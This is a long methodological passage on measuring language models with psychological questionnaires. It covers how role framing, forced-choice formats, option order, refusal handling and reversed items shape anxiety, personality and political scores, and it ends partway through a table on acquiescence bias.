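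The argument holds only if the researchers flipped the scores on the reversed items, as the published scoring rules they followed require. If they didn't, a model that always answered 5 would also score 80, so anyone relying on a maximum score should check the individual answers.

According to the abstract of *Development and validation of the Penn State Worry Questionnaire* (1990), social desirability does not influence responses to the questionnaire. That finding is about people describing their own worrying, so it doesn't show that a language model's scores are unaffected by a role it has adopted from the prompt.

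### A stable schema or a role?

Khadangi and colleagues argue that their results go beyond role-play. They propose that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a recurring way of describing themselves in terms of training, evaluation, constraint and a worth that depends on being useful. On this view, the prompt only determines whether the models express the schema as emotion or as technical description.

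The evidence for the schema comes mainly from the open answers. In three experiments with 425 sessions and no questionnaire, the researchers coded each answer for eleven themes without seeing which condition it came from. Starting a new conversation for every question hardly changed the total number of themes. Banning words such as "training" and "alignment" removed nearly all of those words, but content about shame or punishment appeared in 44% of answers, compared with 42% without the ban. The themes also appeared in a performance review that had no therapist or client.

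These experiments make it unlikely that the stories arise only because a model keeps building on what it has already said. They are weaker evidence against the role-following explanation, because each new conversation removed the history but opened with the same prompt that set up the interview, and so kept the role. The researchers also point out that first answers contained 2.33 themes on average both with and without a continuing conversation. But this match was to be expected, since the model had received the same text in both conditions when it gave its first answer.

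The performance review has a different weakness. Its instruction to focus on "what failure modes you worry about, and how you handle pressure" introduces some of the themes that the researchers then counted.

Some themes also describe facts about language models. When the researchers had the models speak about themselves in the third person and without emotion, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but limits or constraints still appeared in 99% of them. A dry, accurate account of how a chatbot works would count toward such themes, so their persistence is weak evidence of distress.

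The attempted correction is better evidence for a schema. Halfway through some sessions, the interviewer gave an authoritative summary saying that the client felt no shame or fear and did not expect to be replaced. A model that was only following the prompt should have dropped these themes, but the total did not fall. However, the researchers acknowledge that the correction mentioned shame, fear and punishment. The estimate, from 25 sessions, is also imprecise.

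In their summary, Khadangi and colleagues compare the explanations with ten observations. They judge the stable schema consistent with nine and role-play consistent with three. They leave the other seven undecided for role-play, so none of the ten contradicts it. The schema has an advantage in this comparison because it allows the prompt to change how emotional the answers sound. It fits a GAD-7 score of 13 as easily as a score of 0, so it does not predict either.

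Both claims may be partly right. The models may have a stable set of themes when they talk about themselves, while their anxiety scores depend on the role. But the themes may also come from the role, since the prompt asks for a client who is ChatGPT or Gemini, and the best-known facts about such a client are about its training and evaluation. Khadangi and colleagues suggest assigning the models other identities in future work. If Gemini, when cast as Grok, told the same story Grok tells about itself, the role would explain the themes as well as the scores.

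Other researchers have taken a similar result as evidence of role-playing. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to play vulnerable users, partly because it stayed in role without safety interruptions. To check the role-playing, the researchers gave the GAD-7 to the character with generalised anxiety disorder and a depression inventory to the character with major depression. Every character scored in the severe or clinical range on its test, which the researchers took as confirmation that the character descriptions worked. Those prompts described a disorder openly, so they were closer to explicit instructions than the prompts in the therapy study were. But the result shows that a model playing a patient well would produce a high GAD-7 score.

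Khadangi and colleagues tried the original procedure on Claude, but it repeatedly refused the client role, turned the conversation to the researchers' own wellbeing and declined to answer the questionnaires as descriptions of an inner life. They conclude that such scores depend on how a developer trains and deploys a model and are not an inevitable result of scale or therapy prompts. Claude's refusal also means that the scores come only from models that accepted the role, and whether a model accepts it does not measure how anxious or calm the model is.

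### Answering as oneself, as a typical person and as a machine

Researchers can control for this problem by giving the questionnaire under several descriptions of the respondent. Scores that reflect the role should change with the description, unlike scores that reflect the model itself.

In May 2026, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models under three framings. In the neutral framing, they told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire. In the second, they asked it to answer as a typical human and not as an AI. In the third, they asked it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own processing corresponded to the human state in the item, and to give its best estimate instead of refusing. They gave each item in a separate conversation.

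The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the neutral answers. This method finds the weighted sum of scores on which the respondents differ most. One component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models across all 45 questionnaires. Scores on 32 of the questionnaires, including tests of empathy, mindfulness and emotional control, correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute size. A model that stands out on one of these tests therefore tends to stand out on many others, even when the tests are meant to measure different things.

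The typical-person framing helped the researchers interpret the component. For each item, they divided the variance of the models' neutral answers by the variance of their answers as a typical person. A high ratio means that answers varied more between models under the neutral prompt than under the typical-person prompt. Items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy had some of the highest ratios. A score that gave more weight to high-ratio items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Human raters also judged 289 of the items, and statements about inner life tended to go with one end of the component and socially desirable statements with the other. These two ratings and four others explained only 22% of the variation between items on the component.

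The neutral prompt doesn't name a respondent, although Plisiecki and colleagues originally described it as asking models to answer as themselves. One model may treat it as a question about an AI, and another as a request for ordinary human answers. Part of the component could therefore reflect which respondent each model answered as.

The machine framing is a partial check on whether models are confused about who should be answering, since it explicitly tells the model to answer as itself. The main pattern of differences was similar under that framing, and the models still differed from one another about as much, so this confusion is probably not the whole explanation. But the machine framing is not neutral either, because it discourages refusals and tells the model not to consider what an AI "should" say.

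### Two dimensions of self-description

In their July 2026 follow-up, Plisiecki and colleagues argue that the single component combines two dimensions. Dimension A covers distress, loss of control, flaws and improper ambitions, with items such as "Small setbacks can feel like disasters to me." Dimension B covers a more pleasant inner life of warmth, absorption and meaning, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy."

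According to their two-process theory, post-training adds the warm self-description in B, which they call persona installation. It also restricts what a model says about itself in A, but the model can still say the same things about a person. They call this attribution gating.

To test whether the dimensions depend on particular sentences, the researchers wrote three parallel forms of each item. For example:

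- The original item is "It doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in me."
- The paraphrase is "Even little things can make me happy."
- A new item on the same theme is "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason."

They gave all three forms to the 41 models from the first study that were still available. Scores on the same dimension correlated at 0.84 on average across the forms, compared with 0.27 for scores on different dimensions. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.82 and 0.94. Scores on the original items correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months earlier.

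These figures are good by the usual standards of questionnaire design. They show that the scores don't depend on exact wording or on the day of the test, but the correlations between the parallel forms were all measured under the neutral framing.

Changing the framing had larger effects. In the quarter of models with the lowest A scores, agreement with distress items rose from 0.19 under the neutral prompt to 0.47 when the models answered as a typical person, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the quarter with the highest A scores, it rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the low scorers can produce these answers but withhold them when describing themselves. The small change among the high scorers also fits a simpler explanation, that they were already answering as a typical person under the neutral prompt.

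The machine framing changed the order of the models. Their A scores under that framing correlated at 0.60 with their neutral scores, and their B scores at 0.43. Scores on the same items repeated after eight months correlated at 0.93, so random variation cannot account for most of the change. A ranking of models by self-reported warmth would be quite different under the two prompts, even though both seem to be about the model itself.

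### What post-training changes

The researchers next gave the final 48 items to 206 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They could score 183 of the models. The sample included the 67 pairs of base and post-trained models in which B nearly always rose.

Dimension A changed in no consistent direction. It rose by 0.04 on average, with individual changes ranging from −0.39 to +0.41. Model size had little correlation with A among base models (0.11), but the correlation was −0.42 among post-trained models, so larger assistants tended to deny more distress. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, but it held within generations of the same model family.

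The effect was large in one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Before post-training, the model scored 0.47 on A and gave nearly the same answers for itself as for a typical person. Afterwards, it scored 0.08, and its agreement with distress items was 0.37 higher when it answered as a typical person than as itself.

The differences within each pair of base and post-trained models unavoidably combine the effect of training with the effect of the answer format. Base models can't reliably follow a chat format, so the researchers restricted their output to the numbers on the rating scale, while most of the post-trained models answered in their usual chat format. The relation between size and A among post-trained models does not depend on this comparison.

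### High reliability with few reversed items

A tendency to agree is a more serious problem for these scales. Only 4 of the 24 items on each are reversed. If a model agrees with every item at the same level x, from 0 to 1, its score is

(20x + 4(1 − x)) / 24 = (16x + 4) / 24

A model that fully agrees with every item scores 0.83 on both dimensions, and one that fully disagrees scores 0.17. On a balanced scale, both would score 0.5. High alphas and high correlations between parallel forms do not rule out this bias toward agreeing, because a model that consistently tends to agree would do so on every form.

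Plisiecki and colleagues measured acquiescence with two pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed." A model that agrees with both gets a high acquiescence score. Among the 41 models, this score correlated with A at 0.44 to 0.64, depending on the form. In the 206-model study, A and B correlated at 0.36, which fell to 0.03 after a statistical correction for acquiescence. This drop supports two separate dimensions, but it also shows that acquiescence had affected both scores. The researchers note that a four-item index can't remove the whole effect.

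Agreement may also explain part of the increase in B after post-training. The formula implies that a general increase in agreement of 0.15 would raise both scores by 0.10, and there are signs of such an increase. Post-training raised the models' scores on every group of forward-keyed A items, by 0.09 to 0.20. Their score on the reversed items, which describe calm and self-control, fell by 0.22 after reverse-scoring, so they agreed more with those statements too. A change in distress or calm would not easily explain why the models agreed more with both kinds of statement.

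By this rough calculation, acquiescence could account for up to about half of the average rise of 0.20 in B. The rest would still be a substantial change, and B rose for all 11 organisations that made the models. Plisiecki and colleagues corrected for acquiescence when relating the changes in A and B, but not when calculating the average rise in B.

The reversed items on B are poorly suited to settling the matter because disagreeing with them reveals little about warmth or a sense of meaning. One says that society would be better off if people had less free time, and another says that traditional values are the best guide for living. As a group, these items also scored lowest on the researchers' own measure of item quality. A balanced version with clear opposites, such as "Small things rarely make me happy", would show more directly how much of the rise remains.

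### When the framing makes little difference

Some changes of framing move a score by less than 13 points. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) had four inexpensive models simulate psychiatric patients from 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. One prompt described the patient in the third person, as a clinician would enter the details, and the other gave the same details as a first-person self-description. The models then answered several questionnaires, including the PHQ-8, a depression scale from 0 to 24.

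Across 28,800 simulations, the clinician's version raised the PHQ-8 score by an average of 0.32 points. The difference was 0.74 points for DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.33 each for GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect, with an estimate of −0.10. The models filled in slightly different forms in the two conditions, which may have contributed to these small differences.

The framing mattered so little because the task was the same in both conditions. Keough instructed the models to base their answers on how likely the symptoms were for a person of that description, whether the prompt said "the patient" or "I". In the therapy study, by contrast, the prompts changed who was answering and what an appropriate answer would be.

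The 0.32-point effect is smaller than the variation between runs. When Keough repeated exactly the same prompt, two scores differed by 1.7 to 1.8 points on average, so a researcher with one run per framing could not have detected the effect. The simulated scores were also 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every demographic group for which Keough had reliable population data, so the two framings agreed closely but were both wrong. Agreement between framings is evidence that the framing did not cause a score, but it does not show that the score is accurate.

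### Choosing framings and reporting them

The choice should start from the claim that the score is meant to support.

| Claim | Suitable framing |
|---|---|
| How the model describes itself by default | Name the model as the respondent, assign no other role, and allow it to say that an item does not apply |
| How the model pictures people | Ask for the answers of a typical person |
| How the model describes its own states when pressed for an answer | Ask for machine analogues of human states |
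| What users may encounter in an emotional conversation | Use the warm, personal setting in which the model will work |

The last row gives the best use of the therapy study. Khadangi and colleagues warn that a safety check with only neutral prompts would miss how distressed a chatbot can sound in an intimate conversation. This is useful for a mental health service to know, whether or not the model has any distress. The score should then be reported as a description of the product's behaviour in that setting.

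To support a claim about the model itself, researchers need at least two equally reasonable ways of asking, plus the typical-person framing for comparison. If a model gives much the same answers for itself as for a typical person, it may not have been describing itself. Letting the model qualify its answers is also informative. When Khadangi and colleagues invited models to say if talk of feelings would be misleading, the models did so in about 99% of open answers and still answered every question.

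The framings should differ in one respect at a time. A better version of the therapy experiment would cast the model as either a client or an ordinary respondent, with either a warm or a neutral interviewer, and give the GAD-7 after each of the four prompts. The instructions about length, emotional language and disclaimers would stay the same. Adding a role that calls for composure, such as an applicant for a stressful job, would also help. If the scores rose for the client and fell for the applicant, with the model's name unchanged, the role would be the likely cause.

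Each framing needs several runs on each model. The spread between runs shows how large a difference can arise by chance. Keough's results show that one model's sensitivity to framing does not predict another's, so a check on a few models is hard to generalise. *The Average Patient* (2026) studied 17 models as simulated psychiatric patients but tested the effect of framing on only two.

Whether to average the results depends on how the framings change them. The score of one model under one framing has four parts:

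score = model + framing + combination + noise

The "model" part is the same under every framing, and the "framing" part is the same for every model. The "combination" part is the extra effect of a particular framing on a particular model. If it is small, all models move up or down together and keep their order, so an average is a reasonable way to compare them, as long as the size of the shift appears next to it. If it is large, the order changes, as it did between the neutral and machine framings, and an average would hide the main finding.

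Averaging scores across framings is also misleading when the framings put the same model in different categories. In the therapy study, the GAD-7 results were 13 and 14 when the model was treated as a client and about 0 in the other two framings. The mean of the four results is 6.8, which would indicate mild anxiety in a person, but at most six of the 99 scored sessions can have fallen in the mild range, since all the neutral and boundary-setting sessions scored below it and most of the others scored above it.

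Researchers should count refusals and unusable answers separately for each framing. In the study of 50 models, these made up 7.1% of responses to the neutral prompt, 3.1% when the models answered as a typical person, and 3.3% under the machine framing. If some models refuse under one framing but answer under another, the two averages cover different groups of models. A fair comparison should therefore also report results for only the models and items that produced usable answers under both framings.

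## Forced answers, option labels and option order

A questionnaire prompt requires the model to choose one option, the model assigns probabilities to the text that could come next, and the researcher converts the result into a score. Each step can create a score that a less constrained answer would not support, even if the prompt names no trait and assigns no role.

### From prompt to number

Suppose a prompt gives a model the item "I enjoy taking risks" with the options "A. Agree" and "B. Disagree", and asks for a single letter. The model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Say it gives 0.03 to "A", 0.01 to "B" and most of the rest to "As", the first word of "As an AI, I don't take risks."

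What the researcher records depends on the *readout*, the method for turning this output into an answer. *QSTN* (2025), which describes a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, groups the methods into three types:

- *Token-probability methods* use only the probabilities of the options. In a common version, the researcher takes the probability of each label as the first token and rescales these to add up to 1. "Agree" then gets 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.01) = 75%.
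- *Restricted generation* makes the model reply with one of the options, through instructions or by blocking all other tokens. If only "A" and "B" remain and the model always takes the likelier one, it answers "Agree" every time.
- *Open generation* lets the model write freely, and a person or a model then codes the text. Here the code would be "no answer".

The same response can therefore count as 75% agreement, full agreement or no answer.

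Such low probabilities did occur in older small models. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked 26 of them whether various statements were true. In 17 models, the probabilities of the four option letters added up to practically zero. The token-probability method still recorded an answer every time because it picks the most probable of the four letters, however low its probability. For 15 of the 17, it picked the same letter for almost every statement. The options included "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer", but such options don't help if the model isn't doing the task.

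### Forced and open answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested the effect of requiring models to choose an answer. They gave ten models of the time the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Without an added instruction to choose, four models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for about three quarters of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. The model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95, argued for both sides in 63, and refused to give any answer in only 6.

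Instructions to pick an option raised the share of valid answers to at least 80.6% in the GPT-3.5 models but had almost no effect on GPT-4. Adding "or I will lose my job" made the Llama 2 models answer less often. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, we can learn little about the model from its choice.

They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to give an opinion on each statement in free text, for example as a blog post. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose an option but mostly disagreed when it wrote free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The list of options began with "Strongly disagree", so a bias toward the first option would have produced the opposite pattern. The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the reversals come from the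 change of format and task, not from the freedom to stay neutral.

The freedom to answer neutrally still matters for newer models. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 political issues before the Swedish election. Most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the issues, while most of Grok's supported the proposition on 50. A scale without a midpoint would have recorded GPT as taking a side on those 77 issues.

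*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) put the same questions to three small models in several formats. In one story, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 12B wrote "The boy" in free text but chose "Undetermined" from a list. It also strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at maths.

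The format also changed the ranking of the models. Mistral 7B showed the most gender bias of the three when it chose from a list and the least when it wrote freely, partly because models writing freely more often avoided naming anyone. On agreement scales, an average near zero often came from strong answers in opposite directions cancelling out. Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that rating each statement separately is a different task from choosing one answer, so some of these differences may come from the difference in task.

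*The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the left-wing lean reported for many models may come from tests that don't allow balanced answers. The model it studied wrote balanced text for all 84 open-ended political prompts. But readings of the model's internal activity fell almost entirely on the Republican side of the dividing line, so balanced text does not show that a model has no lean.

Studies can have good reasons to force answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the fixed options because its design requires millions of responses, and longer answers would cost too much to generate. It limits its conclusions to how the models score on that test. A forced answer can also be the right measurement if users will force the model to choose in the same way.

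### A model that always answers "A"

In the risk-taking example, a model that always picks "A" appears to enjoy risk. If the researcher swaps the two options, the same model appears to avoid risk. The table compares this model with a second invented model that has a mild opinion and a mild bias toward "A".

| Options shown | Always picks "A" | Mild opinion, mild pull |
|---|---|---|
| A. Agree, B. Disagree | 100% agree | 80% agree |
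| A. Disagree, B. Agree | 0% agree | 40% agree |
| Average agreement | 50% | 60% |
| How often it picks "A" | 100% | 70% |

Averaging removes the first model's apparent opinion and leaves the second with a slight preference for "Agree". But an unbiased, undecided model would also average 50%, so a researcher should report the result for each order as well as the average.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this pull in 43 models, in work published in 2024. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, on subjects such as sex, health insurance and employment. For each question, they read the first-token probabilities of the option letters under many or all orders of the answers, then calculated

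A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

where P("A") is the average probability of choosing "A" and k is the number of options. For the models in the table, the A-bias is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. All 43 models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with up to a few billion parameters.

The researchers also averaged the probability of each answer over the different orders. They measured how evenly a model spread its answers with the normalised entropy

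H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log k

which is 1 if all answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. Before averaging, larger base models had higher entropy, and for any one model it varied little from question to question. After averaging, it was close to 1 for base models of every size on every question. The apparent differences between base models had therefore come mainly from their pulls toward labels and positions.

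Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models. Their averaged answers varied more between questions than those of base models, so the questions' content had some influence. But even GPT-4, whose answers came closest to the census, gave answers nearer to an even split than to the real population's on 19 of the 25 questions. A model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split is a reasonable reply when "does not apply" is missing. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that models' answers resembled random ones on opinion surveys. This fits Pikuliak's finding that an imaginary guesser matched national polls about as well as Claude did.

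### Letter or position?

In that main experiment, "A" was always the first option, so the measured bias could have come from the letter or the position. The researchers separated the two in some of the open models by shuffling letters and positions independently. Both had an effect. Letter bias was more widespread, while position bias shrank more as models grew.

One explanation is that "A" often begins an English sentence. "I" does so even more often, and when the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", small models favoured "I". Using "R", "S", "N" and other letters of similar frequency reduced the label bias somewhat but increased position bias, so changing the labels alone does not solve the problem.

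Averaging a model's probabilities across option orders can reveal a preference that counting its choices misses. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose "A" in all four orders tested, so counting its choices gives a four-way tie between "heat", "light", "solar" and "electrical". But when "heat" was not under "A", it still had a probability of 0.32 to 0.44, and the option under "A" had the rest. Averaging the probabilities therefore puts "heat" clearly first. Researchers who can see only the model's text would need repeated samples in each order to detect this preference.

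Option order also affects rating scales. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the printed scale changed the mean answer of models built on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 0.8 points on a 1 to 5 scale, enough to change how a personality profile looks. The next section covers a separate problem, the tendency to give high or low ratings.

### First tokens and written answers

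First-token scoring takes the most probable option letter as the model's answer, on the assumption that the model would write the same answer in full text. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *My Answer is C*, using 414 opinion questions and six instruction-tuned models. The first-token answer differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B, and in as few as 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but not all.

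The prompt's example of the answer format, which ended with "Answer: C", also affected the results. With this example, the first-token method recorded "C" about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% under a different strict instruction with no example. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options. When the researchers shuffled the options, written answers were also more consistent than first-token answers in five of the six models. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that the advantage of written answers was larger when they differed more from first-token answers.

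This evidence weakens part of the case for A-bias, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues relied on first-token probabilities. But the bias also appears in models' written answers. In Khatun and Brown's study, 13 of the 26 models wrote "A" almost every time, and 11 of these kept choosing "A" when the options were reordered.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of reading answers from ten open models that were predicting how particular people answered a survey. It showed the options in normal or reversed order, with or without index labels, and measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

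| Readout | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Restricted to one option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For the larger models, the choice of readout mattered more than many researchers might expect, while no readout gave stable answers for the smallest. Restricted answers were nearly as stable as free text and took much less computation, but their stability is not evidence that a model would choose the same option if it could decline. The prompts also asked about other people, so the results concern the reliability of the models' predictions about them.

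### Newer models and reasoning

Order effects are often small in models from 2025 and 2026. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of the combinations of model and item produced the same answer in all 33 runs, including 12 with the options reversed. Listing an answer first made it only 2.1 percentage points more likely. In a later stage of the study, though, GPT-5 mini leaned toward the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly and toward the last by 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format, so no single correction for position would work for both.

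Small average effects can also hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved the "unknown" option through three positions in a test of social bias. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time in the other two positions. But the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer on 7.8% of the items, which would matter when interpreting a short scale.

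*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current models. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, on twenty moral dilemmas. Each model answered separately whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. A model that approves of the action should say "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

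Huang measured departures from this pattern on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a pull toward "no" or toward the last option. If d₁ is the bias with "yes" printed first and d₂ the bias with "no" first, then

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a position effect of −0.21 and a word effect of −0.70. Its bias was therefore −0.91 with "yes" first, but the equations give −0.49 with "no" first. An evaluator who always put "yes" first would report a bias almost twice as large as one who always put "no" first.

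In every configuration, at least one pull was distinguishable from zero. Reasoning before answering changed the pulls but did not generally remove them. Claude Opus 5 had only small pulls at maximum reasoning, but GPT-5.6-Luna was biased towards the affirmative verdict itself at every reasoning level, whichever labels stood for it. Shuffling the options can't reveal that bias, because the affirmative verdict is available in every order.

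Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text, without printed options, and had judge models transcribe them. Two families of judges agreed on 99.3% of the transcriptions they both scored. The decisions also correlated with separate ratings of each action's acceptability (median 0.87). So a model's answer to a single yes-or-no question can misrepresent a fairly stable view.

Reasoning also makes token-probability methods harder to use. These methods produced more invalid answers with reasoning models than other methods did, even though Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the reasoning had finished. Reasoning did not consistently bring predictions closer to people's real answers either.

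### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the problem?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid scoring method compared the probabilities of the options. The alternative let the model write an answer and had another model judge whether it was correct.

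On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 with the rigid method and 0.005 with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. Human raters largely agreed with the judge.

Part of the argument applies to questionnaires, because probability readouts can differ from what a model would write, as Wang and colleagues also found. Some of the instability in older questionnaire studies therefore probably came from the readout. A judge can correct this by recording the choice the model expresses in its written answer.

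But all six benchmarks have correct answers, and the judge was given them. When a model has learned the correct answer, its replies stay consistent across prompts, but nothing comparable keeps them consistent for an item like "I enjoy taking risks". Accuracy also stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, whereas a move from 2 to 3 on a rating scale changes its trait score.

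Hua and colleagues' human ratings suggest that stability depends on how well a model knows the answer. For Gemma 2, the raters gave the same verdict across all 12 templates on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions they checked, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. Rigid scoring can't explain the changes on the other 48% of GPQA Diamond questions, because people judged the answers.

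Röttger and colleagues provide a closer test, since their statements have no correct answers. Their classifier matched human coding of the free texts in 99% to 100% of cases. Depending on the writing prompt, GPT-3.5 still took opposite sides on 13 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 10. With fixed options, GPT-3.5 did so on 23 and Mistral on 14. The open format may have reduced the instability, but much of it remained even when the answers were scored accurately.

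### When a model does not answer

Many studies drop refusals and average the remaining answers. This is safe only if the refused items would have received answers similar to those for the other items, which is unlikely when models refuse the most sensitive items.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) shows how much the handling of refusals can affect results. It estimated a slope for each assistant, measuring how strongly its positions varied with the user's persona. On abortion, DeepSeek refused 76% of the time and GPT 7%. With refusals excluded, DeepSeek's slope was about twice GPT's (1.53 against 0.79). With refusals scored at the midpoint, it was about half GPT's (0.36 against 0.70). On Catalan independence, Grok refused 70% of the time, but its slope hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.47.

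Either way of handling refusals affects the results. Excluding them leaves only the conversations in which the model took a position, and scoring them at the midpoint treats them as moderate opinions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) also assigns the midpoint to unreadable answers, which moves the score of a model that often fails to answer toward the centre.

A researcher can instead report the range of possible scores. If a model refuses a share r of the items on a 1 to 5 scale and averages m on the rest, its average over all items must lie between (1 − r)m + r and (1 − r)m + 5r. For example, a model that answers half of the items with an average of 4 could have an overall average anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5. This range assumes that the model has a hidden answer to every refused item. If "does not apply" is the model's real answer, no score is missing and the refusal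 is the result to report.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) warns that the models remaining in its analysis may be those most willing to give confident numbers. Claude 3 Haiku gave a favourability estimate for Donald Trump but not for Kamala Harris, so dropping only its refusal would have left Trump's average with one more model than Harris's.

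Prompts that reduce refusals don't solve this. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) chose a structured reply format for their questionnaire software partly because no model refused under it. But even with the plain prompt, the refusal rate was only 0.07% or 0.19%, depending on the detector. On more sensitive items, the structured format could conceal reluctance that a plain prompt would reveal.

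Repeated requests have a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted refused prompts up to five times, but reported the refusal rates from before the reruns. Those rates are essential because a model that refuses 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, would still answer 74% of prompts within six tries.

Refusals can be miscounted. The search pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) originally missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. The study also counted any reply shorter than 50 characters as a refusal, so for rating questions, where a valid rating is a single character, it checked only the written explanation.

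### Controls

For unordered options, the most thorough control is to present them in every order. Two options need only two versions, but four need 24 and five need 120. Rotating the list, so that each option appears once in every position, requires only five versions for five options, but most options keep the same neighbours.

Rating scales are harder to shuffle because a jumbled scale would be confusing. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half of the samples and converted the answers back before averaging. This balances out a bias toward either end of the printed list, but not a bias toward the middle position, because reversing the scale leaves the middle option in place.

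Researchers should vary the labels separately from the order, for example by using letters, numbers or symbols. Otherwise, a result may depend on one set of labels even after shuffling. *GYROval* (2026) reports that telling a model about the shuffling, or asking it to reason before answering, does not eliminate the bias. It describes reordering the options as the only workable correction for hosted models that return only text.

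A second readout, in free text, tests whether the chosen option matches what the model would say without a list of options. To save money, researchers can collect free text for a random sample of items. The coder should be able to record "no clear answer" and should not know which model or prompt produced the text. *Framing the Narrative* used three judge models under such blind conditions, took the median of their ratings and had people check a subset. If the free text disagrees with the forced choice, researchers should report the score as a result of the forced-choice format, not as the model's general view.

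Researchers should report refusal rates for each item, option order and framing, and count refusals before repeating any requests. Comparing results with and without the refused items shows whether the conclusion depends on them. Limiting a comparison to items every model answered may leave only the least sensitive part of the questionnaire.

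## Answers that lean to one end of the scale, and reversed items

Shuffling the options reveals whether a model favours a label or a position in the list, but not whether it agrees with almost any statement. Distinguishing that habit from a strong trait requires reversed items. Meyer and colleagues based an equation on reversed items and used it to argue that the psychological profiles reported for language models are largely artefacts of measurement.

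### Estimating the trait and the bias

The equation describes a single answer x, before the scorer flips anything:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1 to 5 scale), and the keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reversed one. The respondent's trait level is θ, on the same scale as the answers. The directional bias b is positive if the respondent leans toward high answers. The noise is whatever is specific to one item.

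Noise mostly cancels out over many items. If F is the mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean raw answer to the reversed ones, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes b, and adding the two removes θ:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.4 on the forward-keyed items of an extraversion scale and 4.0 on the reversed ones. It agrees that it is the life of the party, and almost as strongly that it keeps in the background. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.4 and conclude that the model is clearly extraverted. One who used only the reversed items would flip the score to 6 − 4.0 = 2.0 and conclude that it is clearly introverted. The equations give a trait level of 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 and a bias of 8.4/2 − 3 = 1.2.

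If a share p of a scale's items is reversed, the average score after flipping the answers to those items is θ + (1 − 2p)b. The same model therefore gets a different score when p changes.

| Share of reversed items | Score after the flip |
|---|---|
| None | 4.40 |
| 10% | 4.16 |
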